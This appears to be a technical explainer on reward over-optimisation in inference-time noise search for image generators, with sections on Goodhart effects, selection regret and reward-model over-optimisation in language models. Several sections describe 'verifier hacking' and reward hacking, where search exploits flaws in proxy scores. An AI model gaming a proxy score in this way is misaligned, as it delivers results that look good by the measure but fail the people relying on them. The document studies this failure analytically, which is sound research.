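# Reward over-optimisation in image generation: how cheap proxy scores mislead inference-time search

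## Choosing an image by searching over starting noise

Text-to-image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion make a picture from a written prompt and an array of random numbers called the initial noise. Different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and some of those pictures are much better than others. Users can therefore get better images without retraining the generator by drawing many noises, rendering an image from each, rating the images with a scoring program and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers call this inference-time search because the extra computation goes into using the model rather than training it.

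The main risk is reward over-optimisation. The "reward" is the score that the search tries to raise, and over-optimisation means raising an imperfect score so far that what it is meant to measure stops improving or even gets worse. Some searches add a second source of risk by scoring a quick, rough image instead of the finished one, because a good render is slow. They then rely on the rough image to approximate the finished one, as well as on the score to approximate human judgement.

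### How noise becomes an image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. Its developers add random noise to training pictures and adjust the network until it can estimate the clean originals. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and denoises it repeatedly. Some image generators, including FLUX, are flow-matching models instead. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, describes these as learning a velocity field that carries noise to data along deterministic paths. Diffusion models also have an equation that carries noise to data this way, so a search over starting noise works similarly for both families.

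That equation is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that gives the rate of change of something at each moment. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, write it as

$$d\mathbf{x} = v_\theta(\mathbf{x}; t, c)\,dt, \qquad \mathbf{x}(1) = z.$$

Here x is the current noisy array, c is the prompt and z is the initial noise. Time t runs backwards from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean image). The network outputs the velocity v, which gives the direction and speed of change for every number in the array. Following v moves the array towards the average of all the clean images that could lie under the current noise. At the start that average is a blur, because almost any image that fits the prompt is possible. As the noise falls, fewer images remain possible, and layout appears before fine detail.

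No formula gives the end of the path directly, so a program called a sampler approximates it in steps. The simplest recipe, the Euler method, is

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{x} - h\,v_\theta(\mathbf{x}; t, c),$$

where h is the amount by which t falls in one step, and the minus sign is there because time runs backwards. The sampler runs the network once to get a velocity, moves the array a short way in a straight line, and repeats. With 50 equal steps, h is 0.02. Most current generators do this on a compressed array and convert it to pixels at the end. For a 1024 by 1024 picture, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) works on 65,536 numbers instead of about three million colour values.

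A full render takes dozens of steps because the path bends, and a long straight step would leave it. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, note that the gains from adding steps typically flatten after a few dozen. They settled on 30 steps for the model FLUX.1-dev. Kim and Lee (2026), in *ProxySearch*, used 50 steps for FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The number of steps in a "full" render is thus a convention, and the result only approximates the exact solution of the equation. In Kim and Lee's setup, one 50-step FLUX image took about 23 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 processor.

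The Euler recipe is deterministic, so once the network, prompt and step schedule are fixed, the same initial noise always gives the same image. The noise is the natural thing to search over because it is the only input left to vary. Stochastic samplers add fresh random numbers at each step, so one initial noise can lead to many images, and a high score for one of them is weaker evidence about the noise. Changing the number of steps also changes the calculation, so a 10-step and a 50-step run from the same noise generally produce different images, even if they look similar.

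The compute used by a search is usually measured in number of function evaluations (NFE), counted as one per denoising step. The number of network passes can be higher, because many models use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. A 50-step SDXL image has an NFE of 50 but needs 100 passes, whereas FLUX.1-dev builds guidance into a single pass. NFE also leaves out the work of scoring the images. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) object that this makes searches with frequent scoring appear to need less compute than they do. One such search was slightly better than simply sampling images and picking the best when the two were compared at the same high NFE, but not when they were given the same running time.

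### Scoring models

A scoring model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Papers also call it a verifier or a reward model. Five come up again and again, and Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, use all of them:

- CLIP score measures how well image and text match, by comparing the vectors that the network CLIP computes for each.
- PickScore is a version of CLIP retrained on choices that real users made between two generated pictures.
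- HPSv2 is another preference scorer, which its developers trained on a larger collection of human preferences.
- ImageReward learned from human ratings and rankings, and covers both the match to the prompt and visual quality.
- The aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP that estimates how attractive people would find the image, and it ignores the prompt.

Proxy scores use very different scales. In Ye and colleagues' tests, SDXL images made without search averaged 32.07 on CLIP score, 5.22 on the aesthetic predictor and −0.14 on ImageReward. A gain of half a point is trivial on CLIP score but large on the other two.

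### The search and its cheap version

Write F_full(z, c) for the image that the full sampler makes from noise z and prompt c, and R for the scoring model. The search problem is

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; R\big(F_{\text{full}}(z, c)\big),$$

that is, find the noise whose finished image scores highest. The quantity R(F_full(z, c)) is the accurate score. It is accurate only in the sense that it belongs to the image the user will actually receive.

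The simplest search, best-of-N, draws N starting noises at random, scores the resulting images and keeps the top one. More elaborate searches use the scores from one round to decide which noises to try in the next. Both approaches take a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues used 2,880 evaluations per prompt in one set of experiments, enough to render 96 images at 30 steps each. Ye and colleagues' standard setting was 200 candidates at 50 steps each, or 10,000 steps in total. At 23 seconds an image, 200 candidates would take about 77 minutes.

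The cheap version puts a faster renderer in the formula:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z}\; R\big(F_{\text{cheap}}(z, c)\big), \qquad \text{then deliver } F_{\text{full}}(\hat z, c).$$

The search changes only the renderer and keeps the same scoring model, prompt and noises, so the proxy score is R(F_cheap(z, c)). The original many-step model, the teacher, still makes the final image, but it may run only once. *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer* (2026) describes a simple version in which a "Scout" network with about 0.6 per cent of the teacher's parameters previews and scores many noises, and only the top one goes on to the teacher. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) skips the preview image and uses a predictor to estimate the score from the prompt and the raw noise.

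One of the two low-compute renderers that matter most for experiments on this problem is a distilled model, a separate network that learns from a teacher model to produce an image in one to four steps. Ye and colleagues used a four-step latent consistency model, which learns to predict the end of the ODE path from any point on it. Other types of distillation have different training goals and may tie the image less closely to the starting noise.

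The alternative is to shorten the ODE solve, using the teacher's own network with fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 50. This needs no new training, but the larger steps deviate further from the curved path (discretisation error).

The search uses a rough image, made with little compute, only to rank the starting noises, so the image can be ugly as long as it reliably predicts the finished one. People who choose by eye need the same reliability. *Image Diffusion Preview with Consistency Solver* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the user a few-step preview and running the full sampler, 40 steps in the paper's tests, once the user likes the preview. If the preview predicts the final image poorly, the user will get a different picture from the one they approved.

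### Two errors that are easy to confuse

The low-compute search can go wrong in two ways: the scoring model can disagree with people (scoring error), and the low-compute image can differ from the full one (rendering error).

The scoring model and the low-compute renderer are easy to confuse because "proxy" has been used for both. McAllister and colleagues use it for the scoring model, because the "true reward" of a more beautiful or expressive picture has no formula and developers optimise a measurable proxy reward instead. Kim and Lee use it for the renderer, which stands in for the teacher, and the term "proxy score" follows their usage.

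The scoring error is large. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often each scoring model gave the higher score to whichever of two images people had preferred. CLIP did so for 57.1 per cent of pairs, PickScore for 61.6, ImageReward for 65.1 and HPSv2 for 65.7, where chance would give 50. HPSv3, a larger successor to HPSv2 trained on far more data, reached only 66.8. People disagree about such pairs, so a score of 100 per cent is not realistic, but these models still provide weak signals for a search. Picking the highest-scoring of many images makes the problem worse because it favours images that the scoring model has overrated.

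Su and colleagues also held the image fixed and compared a correct description with a wrong one. On a test of where objects stand in relation to each other, CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 preferred the correct description between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. If a prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, any of these four gives a search almost no help in finding an image with that arrangement.

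A better scoring model reduces the scoring error, but even a perfect one would not remove the rendering error. For example, the rough image might show three birds, as the prompt asked, while the finished image from the same noise shows two. The search has then chosen the wrong noise, even if the scoring model rated both images correctly. Rendering every candidate in full removes the rendering error but not the scoring error.

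Experiments also need to separate the rendering error from the scoring error. Comparing proxy scores with accurate scores on the same noises isolates the rendering error. Detecting the scoring error requires human raters, or at least a measure not used in the selection. Rawal and colleagues use separate verifiers for selection and metrics for evaluation because a search will nearly always look successful by the score it was maximising.

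### A worked example

This example uses an invented prompt, "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and four starting noises. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are also invented. The last column shows how one viewer would rank the finished images.

| Noise | Proxy score | Accurate score | Viewer's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 7.9 | 3rd |
| B | 5.7 | 7.4 | 1st |
| C | 6.9 | 6.8 | 2nd |
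| D | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4th |

The proxy search picks C, which has the highest proxy score but ranks third by accurate score, behind A and B. The loss from this choice, called the regret, is the best accurate score in the pool minus the accurate score of the selected candidate, here 7.9 − 6.8 = 1.1. The four accurate scores average 6.8, so on this prompt the search did no better than a single random draw would on average.

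The proxy scores mislead the search because their errors differ between images. A and B each score 1.7 points higher in the full render, while C scores 0.1 lower. Most of the proxy scores are too low, but an equal error in all four would not change the ranking. Adding 1.5 to each would still leave C the winner.

The viewer's column shows how much the viewer likes each image, which regret does not measure. A search with full renders would have chosen A and had zero regret, but the viewer likes A less than C, perhaps because the bicycle's front wheel melts into the door and the scoring model did not detect it. Low regret therefore does not guarantee a picture people like. Here the rendering error happened to cancel part of the scoring error, but that was luck and not a reason to prefer the search without full renders.

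Regret looks at a single choice. To compare the whole ordering, researchers use rank agreement, the Spearman correlation between the orders that the two scores give to the same noises for one prompt. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where n is the number of noises and d is the difference between a noise's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 exact reversal. In the example the proxy order is C, A, B, D and the accurate order is A, B, C, D. The rank differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

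Four noises are too few for a reliable measurement. Kim and Lee used 32 per prompt and averaged ρ over the prompts. Even with 32, two unrelated orders typically give a ρ about 0.18 away from zero by chance, so the average is much more reliable than the ρ for any single prompt. Computing ρ separately for each prompt also matters because some prompts are easy and score well under both renderers. Pooling all the images would count this as agreement, even though it doesn't help in choosing between noises for a given prompt.

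Regret can be zero even when rank agreement is low. If the proxy order were A, D, C, B, ρ would be 0.2, half its value in the example, but the regret would be zero because A still comes first.

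## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

In the bicycle example, noise C won because its rough image scored unusually well compared with its finished image. Whenever a search picks the top candidate from a list of imperfect scores, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, because a top score usually comes partly from the candidate's quality and partly from an error in its favour.

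*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the best-scoring option is, on average, worth less than its score, even if the scores are unbiased, with errors that average zero over all the options. Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the option chosen is worth zero.

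### The size of the effect

A simple model puts numbers on this. Take one prompt and convert both scores to standard units by subtracting the average over all possible noises and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0 then means a typical image, and 1 means an image one standard deviation better. Assume that the proxy score P and the accurate score A are jointly normal with correlation r. It follows that

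$$A = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where E is a standard normal number independent of P. The first term is the part of the accurate score that the proxy predicts, and the second is everything the rough image gives no information about.

Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers, which is about 1.42 for N = 8, 2.07 for N = 32 and 2.75 for N = 200. The candidate with the highest proxy score then has an expected proxy score of m_N. Choosing by P has no effect on E, so the winner's E still averages zero and its expected accurate score is r·m_N. The accurate scores in the pool are also N standard normal numbers, so the best of them averages m_N. The expected regret is the difference:

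$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] = m_N - r\,m_N = (1-r)\,m_N.$$

The same expression gives the average amount by which the proxy overrates the winner, since its proxy score also averages m_N.

| Correlation r | Winner's accurate score, N = 8 / 32 / 200 | Regret, N = 8 / 32 / 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 / 0.21 / 0.27 | 1.28 / 1.86 / 2.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 / 0.83 / 1.10 | 0.85 / 1.24 / 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 / 1.66 / 2.20 | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.55 |

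With r = 0.4 and 200 candidates, the proxy scores would show an average gain of 2.75 standard deviations, but the delivered image would be only 1.10 standard deviations better than a random draw. Picking the best of four or five full renders would do about as well, so the search is worthwhile only if rough images are fast enough to generate. These gains are averages over many prompts, and on about one prompt in eight the chosen image would be worse than the average random draw. With r = 0.1, that would happen on nearly four prompts in ten.

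The correlation is therefore the share of the attainable gain that the proxy search captures. The idea comes from psychological testing. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalled an earlier proof that the correlation directly measures the efficiency of selection if the predictor and the outcome have similarly shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship. Rank agreement can stand in for r because the two are nearly equal under the normal model, where an r of 0.4 corresponds to a rank agreement of 0.38, and 0.8 to 0.79. Measurements like Kim and Lee's thus give a rough forecast of regret.

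The model can also start from the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. If ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal, then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the error is about 0.56 times the variance of the accurate score. The ratio rises to 5.25 at a correlation of 0.4 and 99 at 0.1. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) reach the same regret formula for language models in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a linear scoring model whose scores also depend on some irrelevant features of each answer.

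In this model, as long as r is positive, the accurate score r·m_N rises with every extra candidate. It rises slowly, because m_N grows roughly like the square root of 2 log N, and going from 8 candidates to 200 does not quite double it. The regret grows by the same factor, so the chosen image falls further short of its proxy score even as its accurate score improves.

The proxy is much less useful for choosing among the noises it scores highest. With r = 0.4 over the whole pool, the correlation within the top 1 per cent by proxy score is only about 0.13. Choosing well among the top few noises therefore requires rendering them in full.

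Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the normal model, this means multiplying every proxy score by r, which gives the correct expected value for the winner but doesn't change the ranking. An adjustment can change which candidate is chosen only if it treats some candidates' scores as less reliable than others'.

### What makes the accurate score fall

The accurate score can turn downwards only if some assumption of the normal model fails. One possibility is that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high proxy score then usually comes from one huge error on an ordinary image, rather than from a fairly large error on a fairly good image, as it would with normal errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent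 of the true value and has much heavier tails, raising the required score far enough brings the expected true value back to the average, so the search does no better than a random draw. If the independent error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound instead.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They suggest that, when errors follow a power law, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction drops below roughly ε. Even at a correlation of 0.99, ε is about 14 per cent, so this rule would not support best-of-200, which keeps only the top 0.5 per cent.

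Heavy tails are not necessary, however. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between good and bad candidates whose scores are both normal. Good candidates have the higher mean, μ_c, and bad ones a lower mean, μ_w. If the bad candidates' scores also have the larger spread (σ_w against σ_c), good candidates win in small pools and bad ones win in large pools. The best scores of the two groups draw level at a pool size n* given roughly by

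$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

With means one unit apart and spreads of 1 and 1.3, this gives about 260 candidates. With spreads of 1 and 1.2 it gives about 270,000, so a small error in estimating the spreads can change the forecast about a thousandfold. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or coding problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance, a pattern that eventually makes best-of-N worse as N grows. Rough images could behave similarly if failed renders get erratic scores, some very high.

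In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy's error averages zero at every true value and has no heavy tail. True values are standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. A very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error, because candidates whose true value is that high are much rarer. However high the score threshold, selection cannot raise the expected true value above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the mediocre candidates with the highest scores are mostly those with true values near 1.) Checking that a proxy is right on average is therefore not enough, because selection can still fail if the size of the proxy's errors depends too much on the kind of image.

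The search method also affects how overrated the best candidate is. Best-of-N draws every noise from the same distribution, so a larger N only reaches further into the tail of what the generator already makes. A search that modifies its best noises, or follows a gradient, can leave that distribution and end up where the proxy's errors are largest. A correlation measured on random noises is then a poor guide to how well the proxy works on the noises the search reaches.

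### Random and systematic error

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, which varies between repeats, but not systematic error, which stays the same. Suppose a proxy has r = 0.4 and an error variance 5.25 times the variance of the accurate score. If the error were entirely random, averaging four independent scores for each noise would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise r to 0.66. If half the error variance were systematic, four repeats would raise r only to 0.48, and no number of repeats could raise it above 0.53.

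A deterministic sampler produces the same rough image each time it starts from the same noise, so averaging repeated renders does not reduce the error. The rendering error may look random from one noise to the next, but it is fixed for any given noise. Using two different rough renderers, such as a distilled model and a shortened ODE solve, would help only with the errors they do not share, and would take more time. Averaging regret over many prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average loss but does not reduce it.

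Systematic errors are worse when they depend on some feature of the image. Suppose a rough renderer exaggerates contrast and the scoring model gives higher scores to images with more contrast. A search that builds on its earlier top-scoring candidates would find more and more noises whose scores are raised by this error. If the errors were unrelated to any feature of the noise, each neighbouring noise would have a fresh error, and the search could not accumulate them in this way.

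### Measuring the curve in language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from text generation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a search pushes a learned score higher. Having people judge that many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

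They optimised with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They compared the two on a common scale using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one.

For best-of-N the divergence depends only on N. Rank all possible answers by proxy score from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which works out as

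$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is 1.2 for N = 8, 2.5 for N = 32 and 4.3 for N = 200. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. The best-of-N curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose its form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

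The normal model corresponds to the α term alone, because m_N is close to 1.3d between N = 8 and N = 200, which makes r·m_N nearly a straight line in d. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the shortfall in α to ordinary noise in the proxy. They attribute the downward bend, β, mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on examples in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

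Larger proxies had smaller β for both methods, so the gold score declined less under strong optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach a given gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Penalising KL during reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the experimental settings.

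On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as the number of candidates grows. The experiments included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, which the experiment cannot detect.

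Kwa and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation for the decline. They tested two openly available scoring models and found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause a decline, so they suspect that the errors depend on true quality. The features that inflate scores may be ones that people dislike. Nobody has settled how much of Gao and colleagues' β comes from this.

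More recent experiments also find that accuracy falls when N grows too large. Yu and colleagues used a language model with 3 billion parameters and graded its answers as right or wrong. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and dropped to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Their theoretical model, which assumes normal distributions, cannot produce this fall, because in it best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. When they lowered the scores of answers that were unlike the language model's typical ones, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at N = 512. This supports the view that much of the damage comes from unusual candidates with unreliable scores.

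### How much a better-trained proxy helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to the question with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using up to 1,000 prompts, and tested them on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192.

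That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80.3 per cent for a curve in the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when the training labels contained noise, so the results for these proxies do not show that the square root is needed. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better. With either form, the returns are small, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40 per cent.

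The theory behind the curve is close to the normal selection model. Aouad and colleagues treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and ask how much a searcher can gain with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. The gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching harder helps only while K is the smaller of the two quantities. After that, the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify anything better. The bound explains why gains level off, but it does not predict how steeply a badly chosen search would fall, and the experiment's main fits cover only the peaks.

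Real scores were not exactly normal. In four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the gold scores had skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so they extended further below the average than above it. The best of many such draws will tend to fall short of m_N. For large pools, the normal model may therefore overestimate what even a search with a perfect proxy can achieve.

### From text to images

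The selection arithmetic also applies to images, because it doesn't matter whether an error comes from a small scoring model or a rough render. The KL formula for best-of-N applies too, since it depends only on the number of candidates. But the values of α and β and the curve in M do not. A low-compute image search uses the same scoring model for the proxy score and the score it stands in for, so the error can't be reduced by enlarging a smaller scoring model or collecting more comparisons. The error depends instead on the number of sampling steps or on how the developers trained the distilled model, and we can't tell from the language experiments how quickly more steps would reduce it.

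Extreme errors may be less of a danger with some image scores. CLIP score compares the directions of two vectors, so it has a fixed maximum, and the gap between a rough image's score and the finished image's score is limited too. Results could still get worse for other reasons, such as errors that are larger for some kinds of image.

Measuring the error is much easier for images. Gao and colleagues needed an artificial gold model because human judgements were too expensive, but anyone with the teacher can get an accurate score by rendering the image in full. A few dozen noises per prompt, across a range of prompts, are enough to estimate r and the average regret for a given generator, proxy and scoring model.

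The scoring error can be large even when r is high, because a scoring model that overrates oversaturated colours, for example, will probably overrate them in both the rough image and the finished one.

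## Noise search with the full sampler: errors of the scoring model alone

When a search renders every candidate with the full sampler, any harm comes from the scoring model alone. Ma and colleagues ran the full-sampler experiments that most later work uses for comparison. On FLUX.1-dev, they rendered each candidate with as many steps as the final image and compared three search methods and four ways of scoring.

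### The three searches

Random search is their name for best-of-N, here with 96 images per prompt.

Zero-order search improves a single noise through small changes. It uses only the scores and no gradients:

1. Draw one random noise, called the pivot.
2. Make N variants of it, all at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
3. Render and score the variants, and make the best one the new pivot.
4. Go back to step 2.

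On FLUX, N was 2, so the same amount of computation paid for 48 rounds.

Search over paths steps in partway through the denoising:

1. Draw N noises and denoise each of them down to a low noise level σ.
2. Make M copies of each nearly finished image and add different fresh noise to each copy, raising the noise level by Δf.
3. Denoise every copy by a slightly larger amount, Δb, then score the copies and keep the best N.
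4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, and deliver the best of the N finished images.

Ma and colleagues set σ to 0.11, Δf to 0.78 and Δb to 0.81, so each round removes only 0.03 more noise than it adds. Ordinary scoring models cannot rate noisy images, so this search scores the network's one-step estimate of the clean image. The search therefore has some rendering error until the last round.

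They also tried following the scoring model's gradient, which used more memory and gave no clear advantage.

### Verifier hacking

Ma and colleagues used SiT-XL, a model that generates pictures of a named category, such as "Siberian husky", from the ImageNet photo collection. They scored candidate pictures with a classifier and kept the one with the highest score for the requested category. They evaluated batches of 50,000 chosen pictures with two standard measures. Inception Score rises when a separate classifier recognises the pictures confidently. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the batch's statistics with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

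As the search grew, Inception Score kept improving but FID began to get worse. Individual pictures looked more realistic, while the batch covered less of the variety found in real photographs. A classifier rates one picture at a time, so nothing in its score discourages the search from choosing a similar, very typical husky every time. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, after the reward hacking seen in reinforcement learning. (These searches used 50 evaluations per candidate and 250 for the final picture, so they had a little rendering error too, but going beyond 50 made almost no difference.)

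For text prompts they used DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, and delivered one image for each. They selected by aesthetic predictor, CLIP score, ImageReward, or an ensemble that averages an image's rank on all three. They then rated the chosen images on every score, including those that had played no part in the choice. This is cross-scoring, and it is the simplest test for over-optimisation. They also had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image out of 100 on five aspects, such as originality and accuracy to the prompt. The results for random search were:

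| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

(CLIP score here is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors, which is why the values are below 1.)

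Selecting by either aesthetic score or CLIP score lowered the other, which Ma and colleagues also count as verifier hacking. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor favours stylised images that stray from the prompt, while CLIP score favours a literal match over visual appeal. The losses were small, though, and Gemini's grade rose in every row.

The normal selection model gives a less alarming account of these losses. As with a proxy score, the correlation q between scores A and B is the share of the attainable gain in B that selecting by A captures:

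$$q = \frac{\text{change in } B \text{ when selecting by } A}{\text{change in } B \text{ when selecting by } B}.$$

For the aesthetic score this is −0.11/0.59, or −0.19, and for CLIP score it is −0.02/0.11, or −0.18. The two estimates agree, as they should, although rounding makes the second imprecise. A slight conflict between the two scores is enough to explain the losses, even if no strange images fooled the scoring model. Over-optimisation in the stronger sense would make a quality measure rise and then fall as N grows. With the ensemble, Gemini's grade was 85.17 for 4 candidates, 86.42 for 16, 88.08 for 64 and 88.18 for 96, so it flattened but did not fall.

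Cross-scoring can miss some faults. The aesthetic predictor and CLIP score both use CLIP's embedding of the image, so neither can detect a fault that the embedding leaves out. Gemini is more independent, but it is also a model and may share some of the same biases.

The best scoring model also depends on the task. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects match the prompt, ImageReward beat the ensemble in every category. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Including the aesthetic predictor in the ensemble probably helped on DrawBench and hurt on T2I-CompBench.

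### Does a local search suffer less?

Ma and colleagues expected zero-order search and search over paths to be less prone to hacking than random search. Random search can choose from the whole noise space, so in their view it quickly finds whatever the scoring model overrates. The other two make limited changes to the noises they start from.

The ImageNet results fit this expectation. Both local searches raised Inception Score with less damage to FID. When Ma and colleagues gave zero-order search a larger step size, FID started to worsen after about 1,000 evaluations.

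But FID got worse mainly because the batch lost variety. A search that starts from new random noise for each picture and stays nearby preserves variety almost automatically, even if the scoring model overrates each picture just as much. DrawBench is a better test of overrating because it uses one image per prompt. On DrawBench, Gemini graded random search higher than both local searches under all four scoring methods, by 0.14 to 0.93 points over the better of the two.

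The local searches had slightly smaller side effects. When CLIP score was the target, the aesthetic score fell by 0.11 under random search, 0.07 under zero-order search and 0.08 under search over paths. But the benefits were smaller too. ImageReward, which was not used for selection, rose by 0.25 under random search, 0.19 under zero-order search and 0.17 under search over paths. The local searches seem to have had smaller side effects because they optimised less, rather than because they are safer. A direct test would stop random search once it reached the same CLIP score as the local searches, then compare the other scores.

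Search over paths is also only loosely "local". With the settings above, its first round raises the noise level from 0.11 to 0.89 before lowering it again, which allows large changes to the image.

### The same scores on another kind of generator

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) repeated the cross-scoring on Infinity-2B, which builds an image at 13 increasing resolutions instead of denoising. At each resolution, it chooses from a fixed set of codes. The table gives their results for the best of 390 random images per DrawBench prompt and the time taken to score one image on an NVIDIA H100 processor. The ensemble's time is the sum of the other three times.

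| Selected by | Time per image | Aesthetic | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | none | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic | 19 ms | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIP score | 14 ms | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Ensemble | 58 ms | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

The aesthetic predictor and CLIP score conflict here too, and ImageReward again has no measurable side effects on the other two. In one of Riise and colleagues' examples, for the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor picked an attractive image with no ring. The other scoring models picked images that matched the prompt but had badly drawn hands.

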